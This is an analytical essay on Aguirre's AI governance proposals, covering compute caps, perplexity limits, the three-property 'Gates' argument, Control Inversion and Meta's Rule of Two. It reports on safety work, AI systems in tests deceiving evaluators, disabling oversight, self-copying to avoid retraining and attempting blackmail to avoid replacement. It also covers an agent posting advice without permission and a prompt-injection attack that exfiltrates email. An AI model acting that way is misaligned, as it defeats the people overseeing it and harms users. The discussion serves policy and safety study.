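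Aguirre warns against this in a note, because once a costly system exists, its owner will be under great pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. A legislator who wanted to keep the Gate closed should follow the main text and require the guarantee before training.

Another note suggests forbidding some kinds of AI regardless of compute, including systems that replicate themselves, can improve themselves autonomously or are designed to escape containment. The table also omits these bans.

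### Why the scheme needs a compute cap

A regulator can often judge the three properties only after training, but a developer knows beforehand how many chips it will use and for how long. The cap also limits the damage from a mistake. If a company persuades a regulator that an agent is passive, the agent's training run still can't exceed 10^27 FLOP.

This works only if the cap applies to every model. The main text applies it to "any AI model output", but the table describes RT-4 as any model that "also" exceeds the cap, which might mean only systems already strong in all three properties. The main text must be right, since a cap that depended on the three-property test couldn't cover systems that the test missed.

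Aguirre estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run at about 10^18 FLOP per second, so the speed cap of 10^20 corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster running at the cap would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform the 10^27 operations allowed in training.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the hardware. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Chipmakers could build in a meter that allows a set number of operations and then stops the chip until a "governor", by default the company that sold it, sends a new permission. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away.

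The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and require chipmakers to add the controls. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

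Better algorithms are the cap's main weakness. Aguirre cites research which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general AI, the compute needed for a given ability after *t* years would be

C(*t*) = C(0) / 2.5^*t*

A system that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start would need 1.6 × 10^26 after two years and about 10^25 after five. To keep such a system out of reach, the agency would have to cut the cap a hundredfold in five years. The cap would then be at the bottom of the range for the leading models of early 2025, which millions of people were already using. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would not stay useful for long at this rate, and that rules based on capability or risk might have to replace it.

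Cheaper chips cause a different problem: as costs fall, more organisations can afford powerful systems, and the controls have to reach smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. The same research found that the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, halving roughly every two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is still falling, and faster than the equivalent price for any other transformative technology in history.

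### Whether any model has passed 10^27 FLOP

When Aguirre proposed the training cap, no existing model had used that much compute. By early December 2026, no published estimate for a model exceeded the cap, but one was very close. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats *New York Times* figures that put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. Parekh also gives 18 quintillion calculations for OpenAI's GPT-1 and describes GPT-6 Astra as fifty million times larger, which works out to about 9 × 10^26.

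The research group Epoch AI had earlier listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A margin of 10 per cent is too small to show that GPT-6 Astra stayed under the cap. Developers often keep their totals private, so outsiders have to estimate them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027, and it plans to settle the question from developers' statements or, if there are none, from Epoch AI's estimates. Aguirre's method of counting would also include compute used to prepare the training data, which might already put GPT-6 Astra over the cap.

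Companies could have reached this scale sooner. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the delay mainly to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

The shortage of capacity is easing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reported that the largest data centre of late 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate, the cap of 10^27 FLOP equals 50 such runs, and that data centre could have reached it in about two and a half months. Lee expected the largest site to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the cap in about a week.

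Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier would move from 9 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about a month. In March 2025 a government could have adopted the cap without stopping any existing product. Now the cap would probably block the next generation of leading models, so companies would have much more reason to fight it.

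### What triggers the laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI since the essay appeared. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

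The 10^26 threshold is also the highest at which Aguirre's safe harbour for small systems could apply. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass it, and projected that about 30 notable models would do so by the start of 2027.

SB 53 does test for generality, since it covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A specialised system like AlphaFold would be exempt at any size. The law uses compute as a rough proxy for intelligence. Autonomy doesn't affect whether a model is covered, although the catastrophic risks that developers must consider include serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

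A chat assistant and an agent built on the same model therefore fall under the same law. This makes SB 53 easier to apply than Aguirre's scheme, because nobody has to argue whether added tools make the model autonomous. But SB 53 gives developers little incentive to leave autonomy out, and that incentive is central to Aguirre's proposal.

The obligations are also much lighter, since neither state requires a licence or a guarantee of control before training. Aguirre criticises the EU's AI Act for covering general-purpose AI without treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and the same criticism applies to both states' laws. A company could build full AGI in California as long as it published its framework and met its other duties.

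### OpenAI's proposal for a single measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a figure for the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

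Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. It records how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. Suppose a text has *N* pieces, and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually comes next at position *i*. The pretraining loss *L* and the perplexity are then

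*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^*L*

If the model gives the right piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and this falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. A cap would forbid companies from training models with a perplexity below an agreed value.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

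Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

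OpenAI's models show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Kaplan's post in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

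Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss and perplexity on any test text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

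The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks, so much of their autonomy probably comes from it. A perplexity cap could therefore slow the growth of intelligence and generality while encouraging companies to increase autonomy.

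Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models with published weights and the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure can safely be applied to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap gave companies more reason to improve the later stages of training.

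According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a related measure of how well people oversee the company's AI agents, which is closer to Aguirre's idea of autonomy than perplexity is. But these measures are meant to track the pace of development at the leading companies, so a regulator couldn't tell from them whether the dental assistant needed an audit.

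Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity cap would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could add further limits later. They worry that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the cap was in force, and could then advance very quickly if it were relaxed or one of them broke it.

Aguirre's compute cap would cover part of what a perplexity cap misses, since it counts the operations used in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A perplexity cap would limit the gains from better pretraining algorithms, which a compute cap does not. Even under both caps, a company could make a model more capable by finding a more efficient method of reinforcement learning, and a regulator would have to test the finished system to detect the improvement.

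## The argument that the danger lies in the combination

Aguirre treats systems strong in three properties so much more strictly than systems strong in two because, in his view, the most acute risks come from the triple intersection. The argument for this runs through several chapters of the essay. Put in order, it makes eight claims:

1. Only people now combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the combination is what makes them so effective.
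2. AI with all three properties could replace people wholesale. AI that lacks one can help people or take over part of their work.
3. Generality makes it hard to predict what a system will be able to do.
4. Autonomy lets a system act without anyone checking each step.
5. Intelligence lets a system outpace or outwit its overseers.
6. Almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how to make such an agent reliably care about people.
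7. A system with all three properties could design better versions of itself, which would lead to superintelligence.
8. People could not control a superintelligence.

### Replacing people

The first two claims are mainly economic. Aguirre thinks companies want AGI because a business will pay far more for software that does an employee's whole job than for software that makes the employee faster. If the software lacks one of the properties, the business still needs a person to handle the unusual cases for a narrow system, act on the answers of a passive one, or check the work of a weak one.

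The first claim was true in March 2025 but is doubtful now. GPT-6 Astra with tools probably meets all three of the appendix's thresholds, yet companies have not replaced their staff wholesale. The second claim is therefore more plausible for full AGI, which matches top experts at nearly everything, than for a system that only just meets the three thresholds.

An employer also doesn't need all three properties in one product to replace workers. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as machines take over more parts of people's jobs, then collapse once the machines' share of the work passes a certain point. An insurance company might reach that point with fifty narrow agents, one for reading claims, another for checking invoices and so on. Aguirre accepts that AI would probably displace a great many workers even if nobody built AGI, though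 he expects it would replace far fewer jobs outright than AGI would.

### How the properties weaken oversight

In a July 2025 interview, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), podcast host Spencer Greenberg gave Aguirre the example of someone who connects a language model to their email, bank account and social media, tells it to make money, and goes to bed. By morning, the model might have taken 20,000 actions.

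All three properties add to the owner's problem. Because the system is autonomous, nobody approved any of the 20,000 actions. Because it is general, the owner couldn't have listed in advance everything it might try, such as trading shares, opening a shop or writing to strangers. If it is also highly intelligent, the owner may not be able to work out afterwards why it acted as it did. A passive system would only have suggested ways to make money, and one that could only move cash between savings accounts would have had few ways to go wrong.

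Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that autonomy was the most worrying of the three properties. He called autonomy and control "almost antithetical", because control requires human input and autonomy is the ability to keep going without it. A system that has to come back for approval also works at its user's pace, while an autonomous one could run at 50 times human speed, or as 50 copies at once. These are good reasons to worry about autonomy, but they fit awkwardly with a rule that counts all three properties equally.

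The sixth claim relies on instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they help with some other goal. If a government tells an agent to reduce pollution, the agent can do more with more money, computing power and political influence, and it can do nothing once somebody turns it off. It therefore has reasons to seek all three and to avoid being turned off, although nobody asked it to. Aguirre compares this with companies that pursue profit and end up lobbying against regulation or hiding research that shows their products are harmful.

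Some evidence supports this. Aguirre reports that AI systems under evaluation have deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. He also told Clearer Thinking about an Anthropic test in which a model learned that a newer one would replace it and eventually tried blackmail to prevent this. Researchers deliberately created these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

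The tests also complicate the case for the at-most-two rule, because Aguirre describes the systems tested as relatively passive. If a fairly passive system can already deceive its evaluators, removing autonomy limits the damage it can do but may not remove its motive to deceive.

Generality probably matters here because it brings knowledge of the world. A chess program plans many moves ahead to control the board, but it never resists being switched off, because its model of the game includes only the pieces and the squares. A language model is trained on text about computers, companies and off switches, which could give it the knowledge it would need to resist.

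The seventh claim is that AGI would speed up its own development. Aguirre describes several feedback loops. AI's success pays for better hardware over years, AI helps people design new models over one or two years, and AI writes its own supporting software in days or weeks. Only the last and most drastic loop, in which AI improves itself without people, needs AGI. Researchers who use passive but expert tools could therefore also move quickly towards superintelligence, and the scheme relies on its compute cap to stop them.

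### The fern and the law of requisite variety

Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to "do what the fern wants", the fern could not understand what the company was doing or tell it what to do next.

In a later retelling, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being a newly made AGI, completely loyal to a creator who is a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and it can answer one question a week. The AGI still has to make many decisions on its own, so it is hard to say that the fern is in control. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer similarly argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them.

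The comparison is exaggerated, since a fern has no plans and can't say "stop". People can also check some results they could not have produced, such as a long mathematical proof. But the comparison does show that loyalty isn't enough for control, because a loyal system still has to guess at whatever its owner can't specify.

Aguirre then appeals to the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In Aguirre's rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. Ashby's version concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances in order to keep some outcome steady. Let *D* be the number of possible disturbances, *R* the number of responses available and *O* the number of outcomes that remain possible even with the best choice of responses. Suppose also that, for any one response, different disturbances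 lead to different outcomes. Then

*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

For example, if a power network can fail in 12 ways and its operator has only 3 commands, at least 4 outcomes remain possible. If only one of those is acceptable, the operator would need at least 12 commands to guarantee it.

An off switch doesn't meet the condition about different outcomes, because pressing it leads to the same outcome whatever the system was doing. Ashby's law gives a good reason to think that people couldn't steer a superintelligence in detail, but it doesn't show that they couldn't stop one. To show that, Aguirre needs the sixth claim, that the system would resist, or some reason to think that people wouldn't know when to press the switch. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and explains in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

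The fern and Ashby's law concern superintelligence, but the at-most-two rule begins to apply far below that level. Aguirre concedes that AI at expert level "could be manageable" even if it were general and autonomous, since societies more or less manage clever, independent people. He doubts that AI would stay at that level for long. The case for drawing the line at expert level therefore depends heavily on the seventh claim. If self-improvement were slow or easy to stop, a regulator could wait until systems were well beyond expert level before imposing the heaviest duties.

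### *Control Inversion*

Aguirre developed the argument about control in *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), which the Future of Life Institute published on 13 November 2025. The paper argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power from people instead of giving them more, so the first country or company to build it would soon lose control of it.

*Control Inversion* defines meaningful human control by five requirements. A superintelligent agent might fail all of them, while an AI adviser that only answers questions would do better, even if it were much cleverer than its users.

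| Requirement | What people must be able to do | A very capable passive adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the system is doing and why | Might fail, since its reasoning could be too complex to follow |
| Goal modification | Change what it is trying to achieve | Partly passes, since users choose the questions but may not know about hidden goals |
| Behavioural boundaries | Limit what it can do | Passes, since it can only answer |
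| Decision override | Overrule its decisions | Passes as long as users are willing to ignore its advice |
| Emergency shutdown | Turn it off | Passes as long as users can manage without it |

Three arguments support the claim that people could not meet these requirements for a superintelligence. One is that control is adversarial, because it sets people against a system that is faster, more capable and better at strategy. Any limits they set at the start would probably fail. This argument assumes that the system's goals conflict with its overseers' wishes.

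Another argument applies even if the system is perfectly aligned. *Control Inversion* imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. They can't wait that long for every decision. In Jack Clark's retelling in *Import AI 435* (2025), well-meaning staff gradually find ways to bypass the executive so that the company can run in real time. Clark finds this "quite persuasive", although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies building such systems.

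The slow executive is a better analogy than the fern because the executive is competent, has clear wishes and loyal staff, and still loses control by being slower than the staff. The story also shows why autonomy matters so much. The executive could keep control by making everyone wait for approval, but then the company would move no faster than the executive.

The third argument is that even a workable method of control might go unused. Companies developing AI are racing one another, customers gain by handing it more decisions, and copies of a system could spread beyond anyone's reach.

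*Control Inversion* also distinguishes control from alignment, which people often confuse. Aguirre illustrated the difference to Clearer Thinking with the example of parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. A superintelligence might look after people in the same way, but it would not be a tool under their control.

The paper recommends no policies. It says superintelligence might still be controllable if developers formally verified their systems, by proving key properties mathematically, and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. This supports Aguirre's plan to forbid superintelligence until someone can guarantee control. The paper gives less support to lighter rules for systems with two properties, because the pressure to hand over decisions also affects people who use passive advisers.

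### Why the rule needs more than a dangerous combination

If all eight claims are true, they show only that a system with autonomy, generality and intelligence is gravely dangerous. The at-most-two rule also depends on the claim that removing any one of these properties removes the danger.

A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, so removing any one of them puts it out. A mixture of three poisons is also deadly, but leaving out one of them may not make it safe. A regulator who knows only that autonomy, generality and intelligence are dangerous together can't tell which of these cases AI resembles.

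In symbols, write *A*, *G* and *I* for strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, and *D* for grave danger. The argument from the combination supports

(*A* and *G* and *I*) → *D*

but the rule relies on

*D* → (*A* and *G* and *I*)

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Whether it is true depends on what counts as grave danger (*D*). A system would quite plausibly need all three properties if *D* means that AI permanently takes control of the world from people, but probably wouldn't if *D* means that AI contributes to millions of deaths.

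Aguirre doesn't need the strict version, because his tiers require a safety case and audits for systems with two properties. He could instead say that adding the third property increases the risk much more than adding the second, and that ordinary regulation can handle the remaining risk when a system lacks one of the three. This claim is weaker, but he still has to defend it separately.

### Meta's Rule of Two

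A rule from computer security has the same form and a better argument for necessity. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to protect AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Until researchers find a reliable defence, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
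- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the assistant to collect the user's private emails and forward them. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send messages (C).

| Properties kept | Change to the email assistant | Why the attack fails |
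|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only messages from trusted senders | It never sees the attacker's instructions |
| A and C | It works in a test environment with no real data | It has nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | It can't send the data to the attacker |

The rule works because this attack must go from A to B to C, so removing any one of them stops it. Engineers can also block the excluded property with ordinary software, such as a list of permitted recipients, without judging how clever the agent is.

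The rule is less reliable against other kinds of harm. An agent with properties A and C could read a malicious web page and then post spam or attack another website without touching private data. Yet Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe" and only the centre "Danger", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

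If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions. Aguirre similarly allows systems that are strong in all three of his properties if their developers can guarantee control. But the two rules can classify the same system differently. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works quickly on a company's internal systems with little human involvement. It satisfies the Rule of Two because it reads only trusted sources. If it used a model like GPT-6 Astra, Aguirre would probably count it as strong in all three of his properties.

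An at-most-two rule is therefore most convincing when the harm can happen in only one known way, that way requires all three properties, and nobody else can supply the missing one. Loss of control to an autonomous system may come close to meeting these conditions, but many other harms from AI do not.

### Counterexamples

One of the clearest counterexamples is the expert virology system that Aguirre would move to a higher tier. It is strong only in intelligence, but it could help someone make a virus that kills a great many people.

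In that case the user supplies whatever the system lacks. A person can rent a laboratory, order the materials and carry out the steps, so the person and the system together have all three properties. Elsewhere, Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already try to hire a team of chemists to design a weapon, but would struggle to find people willing to do it. A capable tool would make designing the weapon much easier, partly because it would obey, even though obedience usually counts as a safety feature.

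A passive adviser can also end up in charge. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI gives good advice again and again, until the human role is reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead". That AI can also act by itself, but the same could happen with one that only gives advice, even though the executive would still sign every contract and give every order. If competitors follow their own advisers and do well, an executive who stops to question each recommendation may fall behind.

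People already sometimes follow AI advice too readily. An AI agent at Meta posted a technical recommendation without permission, and an employee followed it. According to ContentGrip's *Meta's rogue AI agent incident shows why autonomous systems still need guardrails*, the advice was wrong, and following it exposed sensitive company and user data for about two hours to engineers who should not have had access. The leak happened because a person trusted the agent's advice. Information Age reports that Meta blamed human error, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had for a 13-hour outage involving an AI agent.

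Concentration of power is a third difficulty. A government could use narrow systems to recognise faces, read messages and predict protests, with loyal officials acting on the results. No single system would be strong in all three properties, and none would have to disobey anyone. Aguirre thinks closing the Gates is the most important step against concentrated power, but accepts that the problem would remain afterwards. He suggests remedies including publicly owned AI, a fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

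Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that his greatest fear is that companies will use AI to pursue simple targets, such as attention or revenue, much harder than they do now. He put a runaway AI second. His greatest fear also has little to do with the triple intersection. Social media companies have already done a lot of harm this way with recommendation systems that were narrow and far below human level at most things.

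### Whether systems with two properties are governable

Aguirre replies that the risks of Tool AI resemble those of other powerful technologies and that institutions can probably manage them. When he asks whether people can manage such tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". He would restrict the public release of dangerous models, ban AI from impersonating people, label AI-generated content, and introduce some form of basic income or assets for people who lose work.

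There is a good case for this reply when the harm requires people to act. A court can punish an official who misuses a surveillance system, and a company can dismiss an executive who approves everything. People also usually act more slowly than computers, which gives others time to notice. When an autonomous system causes harm, there may be nobody to deter, and the system may resist attempts to stop it.

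The reply is much weaker for the virology system. Punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Regulators could still manage this risk by restricting who can use such systems, but they would have to start from the hazard, because counting properties would not reveal it. Aguirre accepts this by making an exception for virology, and a legislator should probably make that exception a main part of the law, with its own list of dangerous subjects.

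People can in principle govern a passive adviser, because they can always stop listening to it. But *Control Inversion* argues that competition makes people hand over decisions they would prefer to keep, and users of a passive adviser would face the same pressure. A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. A company in a competitive market would have less reason to adopt such a rule unless its rivals had to do the same.

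Concentrated power is a harder case, because the reply depends on institutions that may be part of the problem. An independent regulator can restrain a company that gains too much power through AI, but a government that uses AI tools to stay in power is unlikely to restrain itself.

Aguirre's reply is also conditional. He thinks tools are probably manageable "at least as long as they stay comparable" to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The leading models are now well beyond that level and can finish far longer tasks. A version of GPT-6 Astra that could only answer questions might satisfy the at-most-two rule, but it would be much more capable than the tools Aguirre had in mind. If the published estimate is right, his proposed cap on training compute would not have excluded it either.

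The argument is therefore a better case for strict rules on systems with all three properties than for light rules on everything else. It also assumes that a system strong in two of the properties will not become strong in the third, which Aguirre admits is difficult to ensure.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already built an argument around a combination of three properties in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first circulated in 2021. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that meet three conditions:

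- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

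Advanced capability resembles Aguirre's intelligence, and agentic planning resembles his autonomy, but strategic awareness is different from generality. A system might be superhuman at hacking and understand that controlling a power grid would help it, yet be unable to write a poem or diagnose an illness. Such a system could still meet Carlsmith's conditions. A general system could know many subjects but lack strategic awareness because it did not use that knowledge when making plans.

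The chess program's lack of strategic awareness also explains more directly than its lack of generality why it never resists being switched off. If power-seeking is the main concern, strategic awareness may be a better third condition than generality. But generality is easier for a regulator to observe, and a system trained on a large share of human writing will probably know a lot about power.

Carlsmith distinguishes a system that seeks power from one that causes harm by malfunctioning. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but neither the plane nor the reactor tries to prevent the rescue. Systems that don't seek power can also do a lot of harm, but that harm is easier to limit because they have only the power people have given them. This distinction defends Aguirre's reply better than the essay does, because it explains why losing one property might make the remaining risks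 governable. The distinction doesn't help with the virology system, because knowing how to make a virus may be all the power an attacker needs.

Carlsmith also doesn't treat the three conditions as sufficient for catastrophe. The argument has six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet the conditions (65 per cent). People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent). Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40 per cent). Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways (65 per cent), this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying these gives

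0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of these steps requires Comprehensive AI Services to be true. Carlsmith starts by picturing advanced AI as agents pursuing objectives, a habit of thought that Drexler criticised. If Drexler is right that bounded services could do most of what people want, the incentive to build such agents would be weaker, Carlsmith's 80 per cent might be too high, and the danger would be less likely to arise.

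## Whether a system can be kept to two properties

The at-most-two rule works only if developers can keep a system to two of the three properties. In a note to "Engineering the future", the Tool AI chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that pushing very hard on any one property tends to raise the others. He worries most that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

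The note suggests that developers could train "myopic", or short-sighted, systems with a weakened ability to plan, or build pure oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both remedies are for systems that are general and intelligent but passive. The note suggests no remedies for systems with the other two pairs of properties, which can gain the missing property in different ways.

| Strong in | What it offers | How it might gain the missing property |
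|---|---|---|
| Generality and intelligence | Expert answers on almost any subject | Someone connects it to tools, or its training gives it goals |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Expert work in one field without supervision | The field needs broad knowledge, or the developer starts from a general model |
| Autonomy and generality | Everyday errands of many kinds | The developer replaces the model with a better one |

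### How competence lengthens unaided work

Part of the reason the properties rise together is that small errors compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success at each step | Steps at which overall success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 |
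| 97% | About 23 |
| 99% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | About 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 97 to 99.9 per cent lets it complete tasks 30 times as long with the same chance of success. A developer who only wants more accurate answers can therefore add autonomy unintentionally, because the model can also work alone for longer once somebody gives it tools. METR's time horizons have lengthened in this way as models have improved.

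The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often notice their mistakes. If an agent with 97 per cent accuracy corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 3 to 0.3 per cent, and it can manage about 231 steps instead of 23. But if a task includes a step the agent can't do at all, greater accuracy on the other steps won't help.

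The calculation also covers only ability, not what the model is permitted to do. A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy takes no steps if it can only print text. A developer can therefore try, by withholding tools, to keep a system general and intelligent but not autonomous.

### The passive oracle

An oracle could check a diagnosis, forecast the effects of a tax or propose a new battery material, and leave people to decide what to do with the answer. Aguirre thinks this would provide most of what people want from AI. The world already has nuclear physicists who could use better tools, so better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

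The easiest way to make an oracle autonomous is to put it in a loop. A user asks the oracle what to do next to make money, follows the answer, reports the result and asks again. A wrapper like AutoGPT can then take the user's place.

An oracle that avoided action-oriented questions would refuse to tell the user what to do next, but the user could ask what a successful investor would do next, which is a question about facts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that someone could build an agent by repeatedly asking a passive system what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. A stricter filter would make the oracle less useful, since a doctor who asks which drug is most likely to cure a patient is also asking what to do.

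Short-sighted training addresses a different problem. It rewards a system only for its immediate answer, so the system gains nothing by slanting that answer to bring about a later result. This might keep it from developing long-term goals, but it wouldn't necessarily keep it from planning. Language models can write long plans even though the first stage of their training rewards them only for predicting the next word, because the text they learn from contains many plans. Deliberately weakening that ability would also have a drawback, since a scientist may want the oracle to plan a series of experiments.

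An AI's honest advice can lead its owner to give it autonomy. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's means. The owner's most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the post argues that the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The tool could recommend this plan even if it had no wish to be free.

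Very capable oracles could also make later agents more dangerous, since anyone who built a simple agent could connect it to an existing expert planner. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down passive planners, so that agents arrive while the available planning ability is still modest. This is almost the reverse of Aguirre's policy. It makes sense only if agents will be built anyway, whereas Aguirre wants laws that would prevent the most capable ones.

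### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Companies may not want to leave their oracles passive. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in the market because they are more useful and learn better.

The difference between a tool and an agent can be very small. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who used Google Maps as an example. Both a tool and an agent calculate the best action, but a tool displays it and an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because a programmer can choose to have the system only display the action, but another programmer can choose to have it carry the action out.

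The economic argument starts with how long people take. Suppose an AI system needs nine hours to prepare a report and a person needs one hour to check it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the total time. If a better system prepares the report in nine minutes, the check takes up most of the 69-minute total, and removing the person makes the job almost eight times faster.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, as the programs improved, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

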